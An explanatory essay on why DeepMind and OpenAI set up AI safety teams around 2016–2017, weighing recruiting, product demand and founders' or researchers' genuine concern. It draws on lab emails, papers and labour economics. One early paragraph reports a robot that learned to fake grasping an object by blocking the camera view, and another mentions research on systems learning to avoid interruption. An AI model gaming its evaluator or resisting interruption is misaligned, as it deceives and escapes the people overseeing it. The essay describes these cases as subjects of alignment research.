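# Did early AI labs create safety teams to recruit researchers?

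## The early safety teams and the question of why they existed

The founders of the AI labs DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build artificial general intelligence. In the second half of the 2010s, each lab also paid a handful of researchers to study how this technology might cause harm, years before selling any product that relied on their findings. It is not settled why the labs did this. One suggestion is that they were competing for a small pool of scientists, some of whom worried about these dangers, and that a safety team helped recruit and keep them.

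Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most kinds of intellectual work. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) contrasts it with the systems of its day, which each handled a narrow set of tasks such as board games or Atari. A safety team is a group within a lab whose main job is to study how advanced AI could cause harm and how to prevent it. This includes alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Most of the people who work alongside a safety team are capabilities researchers, whose main job is to make AI systems more able.

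A joint project that the two labs published in June 2017 gives an idea of the work. The researchers wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula. The robot began by moving at random. Every so often, a person watched two clips of it, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A second program, the reward predictor, learned from those choices to estimate how a person would rate any movement, and the robot practised by trial and error to raise its predicted rating. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), about 900 choices were enough, and they took less than an hour of the judge's time. In another test, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object held its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. It had earned a good rating without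 doing what the judge wanted, a failure that alignment researchers also worry about in far more able machines.

### The two labs and their teams

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010. Venture funds and individual investors, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, funded its first years. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million, and DeepMind has remained part of the Google group. It had around 400 employees in January 2017, according to *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, NZEdge's summary of a press profile from that month.

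OpenAI's founders announced it on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015) listed its donors, who again included Musk and Thiel, along with Altman, Reid Hoffman and Amazon Web Services. The donors had committed a total of $1 billion, of which the lab expected to spend "only a tiny fraction" in the next few years. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a programme on the risks of advanced AI, recommended a further $30 million over three years. OpenAI was much smaller than DeepMind, with 55 staff in July 2017, according to an email that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

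Neither safety team has a firm founding date. Their first clear traces are two research papers from June 2016. In one, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked out how to let people interrupt a learning system without it learning to avoid interruption. Orseau described the collaboration as "one of the first steps toward AI Safety research" in a University of Oxford notice. The other, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), set out a research agenda on accidents in machine-learning systems. It was written mainly at Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, though one contributor, Paul Christiano, did a small part of his work on it at OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute (2016), a think tank concerned with such risks, welcomed the two papers as part of a trend.

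A lab can publish a safety paper without having a safety team. The next evidence of a team at DeepMind is a Business Insider report that the lab had hired three researchers into its "AI safety group". The reporter could not find out when the group had formed. One of the three was Jan Leike. On 12 June 2017, writing for DeepMind in *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) mentioned "a team dedicated to technical AI Safety". A day later, OpenAI described the backflip project as typical of the work of "OpenAI's safety team" and invited readers to apply. Its launch announcement eighteen months earlier had named a research director, a chief technology officer and a founding group of scientists and engineers, but no safety team. So both labs had an identifiable safety team by June 2017, and DeepMind had probably had one for some months.

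DeepMind also opened a research group in October 2017 to study the social and ethical effects of AI. This group is easy to confuse with the technical team. The International Business Times reported that DeepMind expected the group to reach about 25 people within a year, but its headcount doesn't show how many people worked on alignment.

### The product-demand account and its difficulty

The simplest commercial explanation is that safety research grew because companies needed it to make products they could sell. On this product-demand account, companies pay for alignment research for much the same reason that carmakers pay for brake engineers.

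Later events support the account. In 2020 OpenAI launched what its year-end update called its "first commercial product" (OpenAI, 2020), an API that let other firms' software use its language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had been trained to predict the next word of internet text, not to do what customers asked, and it was often untruthful or rude. OpenAI's researchers fixed much of this with a later version of the backflip method. Hired labelers wrote example answers and ranked the system's own attempts. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, then used it to train GPT-3 to give answers that people would rank highly. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the labelers preferred a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Improving a product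 for paying customers was probably reason enough to fund this research.

The dates are a problem. The same announcement, from January 2022, described this as the first time OpenAI had applied its alignment research to its product, and an early version had reached customers only in January 2021. That was three and a half years after the backflip paper and even longer after the first hires. When the teams formed, nobody was buying a product that needed alignment research, and the research was still some way from being ready to sell. Leike and colleagues reported superhuman results in one Atari driving game, but in two other games, Qbert and Breakout, the method "failed to work at all".

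A lab's pre-product period is the time before it sold a product that used its alignment research. OpenAI's lasted roughly until 2020, when it first sold anything, or until January 2021 if the definition is applied strictly. The term needs qualifying for DeepMind, which did applied work for Google during those years, such as helping to cut its electricity bill. Its safety team, however, published results on Atari games and simulated robots.

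A defender of the product-demand account can reply that companies often hire ahead of need. Drug firms, for example, pay chemists for years before they have a drug to sell. This reply is somewhat persuasive for DeepMind, which belonged to a company with many products. Leike and colleagues wrote that telling a system what people want becomes more important as machine learning moves into the real world.

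Planning for future products is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI's safety team began. The founders advertised the lab as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk privately questioned the nonprofit structure before the launch, but according to OpenAI's own timeline, he and the other leaders agreed on a for-profit only in the summer of 2017, when the safety team was already at work. Planning for products could well have helped the team survive and grow after that.

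Most of the field also did not expect AGI, the technology these teams worried about most, to reach the market soon. Everitt and colleagues cite a survey of 352 researchers who had presented at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Their median estimate for when AI would accomplish all tasks better than human workers was 2061, though some people inside the labs expected it much sooner. Everitt and colleagues offer two reasons to study the safety of AGI before anyone has built it. The first is precaution, just as a city may put up earthquake-safe buildings even where an earthquake is fairly unlikely. The second is scientific interest in how people could control machines more intelligent than themselves. These reasons might motivate a researcher or a donor, but neither involves a customer, so neither explains by itself why a lab would employ safety researchers.

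### Three explanations, four things to explain

There are three possible explanations for why early AI labs had safety teams. The first is that labs maintained them to attract or keep staff. The second is that founders set up safety work because they believed the risks of AI were real. The third is that researchers who already cared about those risks brought safety work into the labs.

These can all be true together. A founder may sincerely fear a technology and also notice that saying so helps with hiring. Much of the apparent disagreement goes away once it is clear what the explanation is supposed to explain, because "why did the labs have safety teams?" runs four questions together:

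- **Creation.** Why did a lab set up a safety team at all, when it could have left the subject to universities and charities?
- **Timing.** Why did the teams become visible in 2016 and 2017? DeepMind was by then more than five years old, and OpenAI had barely started.
- **Size.** Why were they as large, or as small, as they were? The two announcements of June 2017 credit seven people between them, four at OpenAI and three at DeepMind. That is a minimum, and some of the seven had other duties, but it is a small number beside DeepMind's 400 or so staff.
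- **Retention.** Why did a lab keep its team once it had one, through changes of leadership, money and strategy? (This is about keeping the team. Whether the team helped a lab to keep its researchers is a separate matter.)

The Open Philanthropy grant is a better explanation for why OpenAI kept a safety team than for why it created one. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that OpenAI had first approached it about money for safety research. It responded by proposing general support for the whole lab, plus a board seat for its own executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who would oversee safety and governance work jointly with another board member. A funder with those interests gives a lab a good reason to keep a safety team and perhaps to enlarge it. But OpenAI had begun hiring people for the work before the grant, so the grant can explain the team's creation only if the lab had hoped for such money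 beforehand. The grant also did not turn OpenAI into a safety organisation. Open Philanthropy observed at the time that most of the lab's work went into advancing the state of the art.

The recruiting explanation is also a commercial one, if "commercial" means competing for a scarce input. OpenAI had neither customers nor shareholders in 2016, but it needed machine-learning scientists and went after the same people as the largest technology companies. Popular Science's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Continues To Poach Talent* covered one batch of recruits, which included Dario Amodei from Google Brain. A nonprofit can compete for staff as hard as any company, as a charity hospital does when it bids against private clinics for surgeons. If a lab paid for safety research because it helped with hiring, its demand for the research was what economists call derived demand, meaning demand for one thing because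 it helps to obtain another.

### An uneven record

Much more evidence about motives is public for OpenAI than for DeepMind. Musk's lawsuit against Altman made many of the OpenAI founders' private emails public, and OpenAI published more in March and December 2024 to argue its side. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both sets. DeepMind has no comparable public record, so outsiders have to rely on papers, blog posts and press coverage. DeepMind did not immediately respond when Business Insider asked for comment on its new safety hires. If the available evidence shows OpenAI's leaders discussing recruitment in private but not DeepMind's, the most likely reason is that DeepMind's emails have not been disclosed in a court case.

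OpenAI's record also has weaknesses. The emails became public through a dispute in which each side wanted to look good, and parts are blacked out. They were written mostly by the lab's leaders, with little from the safety researchers. Even the public documents need checking against early copies. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the launch text under its release date, including the hope that AI would be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own page, the sentence now ends "as possible", without "safely".

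## The view that safety teams were a way to recruit

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AI labs, thinks that safety work helps them hire. Some time between May 2023 and August 2024, he posted *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites popular with people who worry about AI risk. He mainly argues that safety researchers do more harm than good by working at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. One reason he gives is "safety-washing", in which a lab that looks serious about safety finds it easier to "recruit idealistic capability researchers", lobby politicians and market its products.

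Ellen was writing about companies that already had products and customers. He supported the recruiting claim with a couple of mocking slogans but cited no cases. He also claimed only that safety work helps with recruiting, not that any lab set up a team for that purpose. Still, recruiting is the item on his list that best fits the early years, when OpenAI had no customers and there was hardly any AI regulation to lobby about.

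The debate under his post helps show how the effect could work. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on doing good with their careers, ran a job board of positions "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems, including some at AI labs. Ellen had complained to the charity that some of the lab jobs had little to do with safety. It removed one, a software engineering job, but he found that it still listed others, such as prompt engineer and IT support. A staff member replied that working at a lab, even outside safety, can be the best career step for some people. Another commenter recommended capabilities jobs in particular, arguing that someone less worried about the risks would otherwise fill them.

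Both replies rejected Ellen's advice. But they were about people who would help to build AI partly because they want it to be safe, and these are the recruits he was describing. They would probably avoid a lab that seemed reckless. So such recruits existed by 2023 or 2024, and a respected adviser was sending them to the labs. It is much less clear whether there were enough of them in 2016 to matter.

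### What scientists will give up in pay

Suppose two labs offer a researcher the same work at the same salary, but only one has a safety team. If she cares about the risks of AI, she will choose the lab with the team. She would still choose it if it paid a little less, as long as the team mattered more to her than the lost pay. Economists call this difference in pay a compensating differential. It is the pay a worker gives up for a job feature they value, or the extra pay they demand for one they dislike, such as night shifts.

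How much an employer can save this way depends on how many others offer the same thing. If twelve researchers care about safety and the only lab with a safety team has five vacancies, it can fill all five with people who will accept lower pay. If four other labs then set up safety teams, all five labs have to bid for the same twelve people, and most of the saving disappears. A lab that then closed its team would still lose the researchers who cared about safety to the other labs. Dario Amodei later used the phrase "race to the top" for this kind of pressure on labs to match each other's safety practices.

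Ordinary salary data make it hard to tell whether scientists accept lower pay for things they value. The best scientists tend to get both the highest salaries and the most freedom, so comparing different people can make it look as if scientists give up no salary for freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern instead compared several job offers to the same person. He surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral fellowship and looking for a long-term job. If one of them had an offer from a firm that allowed her to publish and another from a firm that didn't, her ability couldn't explain the difference in salary.

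Stern's main sample covered 164 job offers to 66 people, according to Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, lecture notes for an MIT economics course. For each offer, Stern recorded the starting salary, whether the employer let scientists publish, how strongly it encouraged them to, and whether they could continue their earlier research. Across the whole sample, jobs with more of these freedoms paid slightly more, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. When Stern compared offers made to the same person, jobs with more of these freedoms paid about 20% less. The trade-off also appeared when he left out university jobs, so low university salaries weren't the only cause.

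This is good evidence that some scientists give up a lot of money for features of a job, but it is weaker evidence about safety teams. Stern's biologists accepted lower pay for freedom in their own work, while a capabilities researcher at a lab with a safety team gets only the knowledge that colleagues are working on the risks. As Williams points out, the biologists may also have wanted to publish because papers would help them get their next job. A colleague's safety research does much less for a capabilities researcher's career. DeepMind and OpenAI also published research, so a scientist who took a pay cut to join either of them may have done so in order to publish.

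Williams also sets out Stern's mathematical model, which carries over to safety teams quite easily. A firm hires one scientist, whose ability is γ. It can pay a fixed cost, δ, to become the kind of place where scientists publish. If it does, the job is worth an extra αγ to the scientist, and her work is worth an extra βγ to the firm. She can bargain for a share of that extra output, φ. Her pay therefore changes by γ(φβ − α), rising with her share of the output and falling with the value she puts on the freedom. Subtracting this change and the fixed cost from the extra output shows that the firm gains if

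γ(α + (1 − φ)β) > δ.

For a safety team, δ is the cost of the team, α is how much other researchers value having it, and β is how much more productive it makes them. If the team is purely a way to recruit, β is zero and the condition becomes αγ > δ, so the lab gains only if researchers give up more in pay than the team costs. A real lab can add up what its many researchers each give up and compare the total with the cost of one team. Stern assumed that more able scientists value scientific freedom more, so in his model employers save the most on the scientists they most want to hire.

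Companies may find this kind of bargain more attractive when they are far from a product. Williams describes a model in which Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein start from Stern's result and ask when scientists should choose their own projects. Their example is a drug that takes ten stages of research and is worth $10 billion, but only if every stage succeeds. By the last stage, salaries are trivial compared with the drug's value, so a company does best to pay what it must and tell its scientists what to do. At the first stage, the drug will probably fail at some point, so its expected value is much lower and saving on salaries matters more. AGI research in 2016 looked more like the first stage than the last. If the model applies, the labs had good reason then to offer researchers something besides money, and that reason would weaken as they got closer to a product.

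### Missions and messages

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a declared mission. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, studied such organisations, including public bureaucracies and private nonprofits, whose workers often believe in the mission. In their model, an organisation becomes more efficient when it hires people who share its mission, partly because it has less need for strong financial incentives such as performance bonuses. This should matter in research, where a manager may not know for years whether someone's work was any good.

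A safety team could help with this matching. Someone who wants AGI to go well can't easily tell from a mission statement whether a lab is sincere, but she can see whether it pays anyone to work on safety. Besley and Ghatak also warn that matching can entrench "bureaucratic conservatism". People recruited for a lab's mission may resist when its leaders want to change direction.

Experiments give more direct evidence that workers ask for less pay from an employer they think well of. *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports two, in which the workers didn't know they were being studied. In one, Burbano posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do tiny jobs for a few cents each. After a short survey, she asked 434 workers for the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a one-minute job. She then picked a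 payment at random, and only workers who had asked for that amount or less could do the job. This gave them a reason to answer honestly, since asking for too much could lose them work they would have been happy to do.

Before they answered, 342 of the workers read a message about the company's gifts to charity, and the other 92 did not. Those who read it asked for an average of 14.0 cents, compared with 15.8 cents for the others. This gap of about 12% is only marginally significant, so chance could plausibly explain it. The effect was much clearer among workers with perfect approval ratings. Without the message, these workers asked for about 7 cents more than everyone else, and the message removed most of that difference. This gives the recruiting view some support, because the labs were competing mainly for the best researchers.

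The other experiment used a real start-up, which advertised two data-entry jobs on Elance, a website for freelancers. Burbano showed some applicants, chosen at random, a message that the company wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. Their bids averaged $73.10, 44% less than the $130.59 average for applicants who hadn't seen it. But there were only 79 bids, and a few very high ones widened the gap. When Burbano removed the top and bottom 2% of bids and adjusted for some differences between the applicants, the gap was about $33. The message also mentioned excellent service to consumers, so Burbano couldn't be sure how much of the effect came from social responsibility.

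To explain the effect, Burbano surveyed the workers after the Mechanical Turk experiment. Those who saw the charity programme as a sign that the company would treat its workers well asked for less pay. Those who said it made them feel good did not clearly ask for less once she allowed for their other answers. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a safety team might appeal even to researchers who think AGI is a distant fantasy, if they take it as a sign of a thoughtful employer. But a lab has cheaper ways to show that it treats people well.

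An obvious objection is that a lab could put a paragraph on its website instead of paying for a whole team, since Burbano's messages were a few sentences long and cost almost nothing. The best reply is that a scientist choosing where to spend the next several years has much more reason to check what an employer says about itself than a freelancer bidding for a small job. She can ask who works on safety, read their papers and talk to them at her interview. She learns very little from a paragraph, because any lab can write one, but it is much harder to fake employing several good researchers and letting them publish.

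### When a safety team pays for itself

For a lab with many staff, the calculation has four parts. A safety team pays for itself if

pay saved + surplus from extra hires + value of the research to the lab > cost of the team.

The pay saved is the total pay that researchers give up because the lab has a safety team. An extra hire is someone who would not have joined without the team, and the surplus is what that person is worth to the lab beyond their pay. The value of the research covers anything the lab can use directly, such as a method that improves a product. The cost is mostly salaries and computing. Any pay cut that an extra hire accepts counts toward the surplus, not the pay saved, to avoid counting the same money twice.

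Here is an example with invented numbers. A safety team costs $2.0 million a year. Because of it, ten researchers each accept $100,000 less than they would otherwise want, which saves $1.0 million. The team also attracts two extra researchers, each worth $600,000 a year more than the lab pays them, which adds $1.2 million. The total is $2.2 million, so the team pays for itself even if nobody uses its research. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions.

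| Invented case | Pay saved | Surplus from extra hires | Value of research | Total | Covers the $2.0M cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1.0M | $1.2M | $0 | $2.2M | Yes |
| Researchers give up half as much pay | $0.5M | $1.2M | $0 | $1.7M | No |
| One extra hire instead of two | $1.0M | $0.6M | $0 | $1.6M | No |
| Half as much pay given up, but the research has some use | $0.5M | $1.2M | $0.4M | $2.1M | Yes |

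The result is quite sensitive to the assumptions. With two extra hires, the ten researchers have to give up at least $80,000 each for the lab to break even. At the discount Stern found, a researcher would give up $100,000 only if she could earn $500,000 a year elsewhere. Some researchers may have been paid that much, but a discount as large as Stern's seems optimistic for a safety team that most of them would never work in. If the lab saved little on pay, the argument depends mainly on the extra hires. It could still hold, because losing one outstanding scientist to a rival could cost a lab far more than a junior safety researcher's salary.

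The size of the lab also matters. If a $2.0 million safety team had to pay for itself through lower salaries alone, DeepMind would have needed to save $5,000 on each of its roughly 400 staff, and OpenAI about $36,000 on each of its 55. By this calculation, a safety team was a much cheaper perk per employee for DeepMind, although a small lab might get more from each extra hire.

The sum also leaves out researchers put off by the team. A researcher who finds talk of AI risk silly or alarmist might go elsewhere, or might want more pay to work at a lab that takes it seriously, which would be a compensating differential in the other direction. The recruiting view therefore holds only if the lab gained more from the scientists who liked the idea of a safety team than it lost from those who disliked it.

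### Whom the team attracts

One version of the recruiting view is that capabilities researchers who want a responsible employer join or stay at a lab partly because it has a safety team. This can explain why a lab would pay for safety research that it never expects to use.

A narrower version of this view is that a safety team attracts only safety researchers. A lab with a safety team almost certainly finds it easier to hire them, but this explains very little about why a lab would create the team. Attracting safety researchers benefits a lab only if their work has some further value to it.

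A lab could value safety research for several reasons. The research might turn out to improve products, as OpenAI's did after 2020, but then the explanation is product demand. It might bring in money from donors who care about safety, such as Open Philanthropy. Or the founders might want the research done for its own sake, in which case hiring is a means to that end rather than the motive.

Some researchers don't fit neatly into either version. A scientist might agree to join only if she can work on safety one day a week and on making systems more capable the other four. The lab has then recruited her mainly for capabilities work, even if her name appears on safety papers. This could easily have happened at OpenAI and DeepMind, where some of the people who wrote early safety papers had other duties. A list of who wrote those papers therefore can't settle which version is right. It would help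 more to know what else they worked on and whether they would have joined without the safety work.

The capabilities version explains a good deal about the early teams. A lab could have left safety research to universities, or funded it there, but an in-house team is probably more persuasive to a job candidate than a donation to a university. The team could be small, because it only had to be large enough to convince people that the lab was serious. Its timing would make sense if competition for researchers increased around 2016, when OpenAI was starting to hire. Once people had joined partly because of the team, closing it would look like a broken promise, so a lab might keep a team that it would no longer bother to create.

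An explanation that fits this neatly could still be wrong, since it is easy to think of a reason why almost any feature of a lab might help with hiring. Free lunches help too. If the recruiting view is right, four things should show up in the record:

1. Leaders should mention safety when they discuss hiring. Private discussions are better evidence than public ones, because a job advert is meant to make the employer sound good. It would be especially telling if a leader proposed safety work because it would bring in a particular scientist, or worried that neglecting it would drive one away. This is much easier to check for OpenAI than for DeepMind, because of the published emails.

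2. The labs should show their safety work to candidates, including candidates for capabilities jobs. OpenAI's invitation to apply in its June 2017 announcement is a weak example, because an advert for safety jobs naturally describes safety work. A founder who sincerely feared AI would probably bring up safety with candidates too, so even a strong example would fit more than one explanation.

3. Capabilities researchers should give the safety work as a reason for joining. What people say about their own motives can be flattering, so it would be more convincing if they had turned down better-paid offers from labs without safety teams. The ideal test would copy Stern's method and compare several offers to the same researcher, some from labs with a safety team and some from labs without one.

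4. Losing the safety work should cost a lab staff. When a safety team closes, its own members will often leave, which is no surprise and says little about recruiting. The important question is whether capabilities researchers leave as well, or whether the lab has to pay more to keep them.

The first two are mainly about what the leaders intended, and the other two are about whether the team helped with recruiting. A safety team might attract excellent researchers even though nobody planned it that way, or leaders might set one up to impress candidates who turn out not to care.

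## The views that founders or researchers wanted safety work for its own sake

Two main views compete with the idea that early AI labs created safety teams to recruit researchers. One is that the labs created the teams because their founders believed AI posed serious risks. The other is that the teams came from researchers who were already worried about those risks before they joined. On both views, someone wanted safety research for its own sake, whether or not it helped with hiring.

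Founders' current accounts of why they wanted safety work are of limited use because they now have a lot at stake. When Musk's lawsuit came to trial in spring 2026, he presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. Altman replied that only a for-profit company could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes how each side attacked the other's sincerity. Statements founders made before they had any staff to recruit or keep are better evidence.

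### Legg's warnings before DeepMind

Shane Legg's views are the clearest. On 31 October 2009, about a year before he co-founded DeepMind, he gave a talk on machine superintelligence to 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009) summarised it two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*. On his last slide, Legg assumed that by the early 2020s powerful computers would be widely available, and that researchers would have strong learning algorithms and a fair understanding of how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, and those with promising results would get time on supercomputers about a thousand times faster than a desktop machine. But nobody would have a practical theory of "Friendly AI", the usual name at the time for AI that stays safe for humanity however intelligent it becomes.

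There is little doubt about what Legg said, because Wood wrote his summary almost immediately after the talk and Legg's slides were online. It is less clear how much importance he gave it. Wood admitted that it might be unfair to concentrate on the last of 43 slides, and Legg spent about 100 minutes of the talk on how machines might learn to do many different things.

In a blog post from the same year, Legg described how he would organise the work. He disagreed with the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the dangers of AGI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He thought it wanted a single, centrally coordinated project that would build only a provably correct design, and that this would almost certainly fail. He suggested a parent organisation that would back several promising teams, drop the unsuccessful ones, and develop general ideas about safety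 in the background. Once a team made serious progress, the focus would shift to making its design as safe as possible.

A founder who feared AGI could respond without creating a safety team, by staying out of the field, giving money to a university, or deciding that the safest course is to build AGI before someone worse does. Legg's plan connects the fear to a safety team because it puts safety research inside the organisation building AGI. He wrote the plan before he had a company.

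If Legg was worried in 2009, the plan may also explain why there is no trace of a safety team at DeepMind until 2016. He may have been waiting for the serious progress he had written about. In January 2016 DeepMind announced that its AlphaGo system had beaten a strong human player at the board game Go, and its paper on interrupting learning systems followed five months later. This is weak support, since "serious progress" is vague enough to fit several other dates.

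Legg kept warning about AGI after DeepMind opened. In a 2011 interview he called it "my number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance that human-level AI would lead to human extinction within about a year at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", but didn't think anyone had a good estimate. He also doubted that abstract safety analysis could get far until people understood how AGI would work, which may be another reason for the late start.

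By 2011 he did have people to recruit, but talking about AGI's dangers was a strange way to do it, because most AI researchers dismissed his forecasts. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent, "thought I was pretty crazy", he told TIME in 2023. He often raised AGI and its dangers with job applicants to "see how they react to it", and found that many thought the subject "completely bonkers". He said he wanted people who were comfortable thinking beyond the current state of the art.

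This counts against the simplest version of the recruiting view, in which a lab talks about safety because candidates like to hear it. Legg used the subject partly to filter candidates. But filtering is still a hiring method, and the people who passed probably shared more of DeepMind's mission than those who didn't. Legg was also speaking from memory in 2023 and didn't say which years he meant.

Legg spent much of his time at DeepMind on hiring, according to NZEdge, and TIME describes him as the leader of its technical safety team. TIME's wording suggests that he had led the team since the company's founding in 2010, but the first trace of the team is from 2016. The wording may mean only that he was responsible for safety before the team existed.

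### The ethics board in the sale to Google

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to make sure nobody abused the technology. The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* reports that the public first heard of the board through a leak to The Information, a technology news site, and that senior people at DeepMind later confirmed it existed.

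There is less evidence about what the board did. In January 2016 Hassabis told the Guardian that "we have convened our ethics board", and that its purpose at that point was mainly to educate its members. A year later DeepMind still refused to say who was on it or what it discussed. A LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, mentions one meeting at Musk's company SpaceX. Musk and Reid Hoffman attended, and Hassabis felt betrayed when they later backed OpenAI.

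Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor, told the Guardian that Google's offer was not the best financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board. If he is right, the founders gave up money to get the board, which people rarely do for a principle they don't hold. But he also said that he "wasn't privy to the details of the negotiations", and he worried about AI himself, so he may have been inclined to see the deal this way.

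Mallaby's history supports half of Tallinn's story. The *Book review* confirms that Facebook offered more than Google but gives other reasons for DeepMind's choice. Hassabis turned Facebook down because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, didn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing, and he chose Google mainly because it could provide enough computing power. Suleyman was the leader keenest on the board. So DeepMind probably did turn down a higher bid, but it is uncertain how much the board influenced that decision.

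DeepMind's board does not look like a way to recruit, because the public learned of it only through a leak. DeepMind might have told candidates about it privately, but keeping the members secret would have made it less persuasive.

The board's job was to oversee how Google used AI, so it was not a safety team either. DeepMind's founders might have wanted it just to protect their independence from Google. The board still suggests that some of DeepMind's leaders took the risks seriously in 2014, but we can't infer much from it about why the lab hired alignment researchers two years later.

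### What Altman wrote to Musk

OpenAI's founders discussed safety by email before the lab existed. In the earliest exchange in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, dated 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. On 24 June he proposed a lab that would create "the first general AI" and said that "safety should be a first-class requirement". Musk replied the same day, "Agree on all".

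In the same June email, Altman proposed that a group of five, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious. Researchers would get a competitive salary and shares in companies backed by Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman ran. He thought the shares would remove some of the conflict of interest because their value would not depend on what the researchers built. He also considered it safest for AI to empower many individuals.

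These ideas are about who should control AGI and who should profit from it. Altman wanted to begin with 7 to 10 people, and he didn't suggest that any of them should study safety. None of the 2015 emails in the collection mentions a safety team. A founder could sincerely believe everything in the June email and still see no need for a safety team.

Altman's email of 20 November said the lab's bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. Musk replied within two hours, objecting to the lab's ties to Y Combinator, but he didn't comment on the safety rule.

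Altman may have meant the contract rule to assure researchers that the lab would be careful, which would help recruit those who were worried. But the rule would also have let the board stop a scientist from releasing her own work, and the biologists in Scott Stern's study accepted lower pay to avoid such restrictions. If the rule was mainly meant to restrain researchers, Altman was willing to make hiring a little harder for the sake of safety. His one sentence on the subject is compatible with either purpose.

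It is also unclear whether the rule was ever written into a contract. Two days later Greg Brockman, who became OpenAI's chief technology officer, showed Musk the email he had been sending with job offers. It covered pay, benefits and paperwork still to come, but not the safety rule. Hiring was therefore already under way, and only the June email was written before the lab had made any offers. Even in that email, Altman asked Musk for help attracting the best people. He thought Musk's public support would be useful for recruiting, but he didn't say the same of safety.

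Although these emails were private, Altman was writing to Musk, a possible funder who was known to fear AI. Someone who cared nothing about safety would have had a strong reason to write the same sentence. Musk had already tried to buy DeepMind, allegedly to safeguard it for humanity. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he went on to pledge $1 billion to OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, more than anyone else at the time.

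Altman was also thinking about presentation. He and Musk had discussed a letter on AI regulation, and he advised waiting to release it until the lab was under way, so that he could pair it with a message about what constraints the world needed. This isn't sinister, but it makes a single sentence about safety harder to take at face value. The emails are modest evidence that Altman believed in the risk. Stronger evidence would be a record of him arguing for safety work with someone who didn't want it.

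### Researchers who were already worried

The researcher-led account begins with people who were studying the dangers of AGI before any lab employed them to. MIRI was one of their main centres. Open Philanthropy (2013) published a conversation about MIRI's strategy in which Holden Karnofsky, later OpenAI's funder and board member, asked whether MIRI aimed both to do useful research and to attract the right community of people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied, "I guess so." He added that he had never had much hope of approaching some AGI project 30 years later, just before it destroyed the world, and handing over results that would make it safe.

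If outsiders can't fix an AGI project at the last minute, it makes sense for people who understand the danger to join it early. Yudkowsky didn't draw that conclusion about DeepMind, and much of MIRI's own work was very different from the labs' work. For example, one project discussed in the same conversation was in mathematical logic. But a researcher who shared his worry and preferred to work with real learning systems had an obvious reason to look for a job at a lab.

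A researcher who wanted to do safety work for its own sake would also have wanted colleagues at an AI lab, because finding out what the latest systems could do meant knowing the people who built them. The charity evaluator GiveWell's guide, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, recommended Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a detailed account of the risks. But GiveWell knew of no single good source on recent progress in AI and had relied mainly on conversations with AI researchers.

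Computing power was probably a smaller attraction at first. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk that "until very recently" academics had as much effective computing power as companies, because nobody could make large numbers of chips work together on one fast experiment. He thought this had changed within the previous year. So a safety researcher who joined a lab in 2016 mainly gained colleagues. After 2017, researchers who stayed outside the labs were also falling behind on computing power.

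The final step for researchers was to persuade a lab to let them work on safety, and perhaps to build a team. The lab's role was more to allow this work when someone asked than to look for people to do it.

The view that researchers wanted safety work for its own sake fits the beginning of OpenAI's team quite well. The founders' 2015 emails describe no safety team, yet the lab had one by June 2017, after people like Paul Christiano had arrived. By then it was also advertising for more safety researchers, so it was doing more than permitting the work. There are signs that safety work reached DeepMind in the same way. A researcher from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute co-wrote DeepMind's first known safety paper, and Victoria Krakovna, one of its safety researchers, co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

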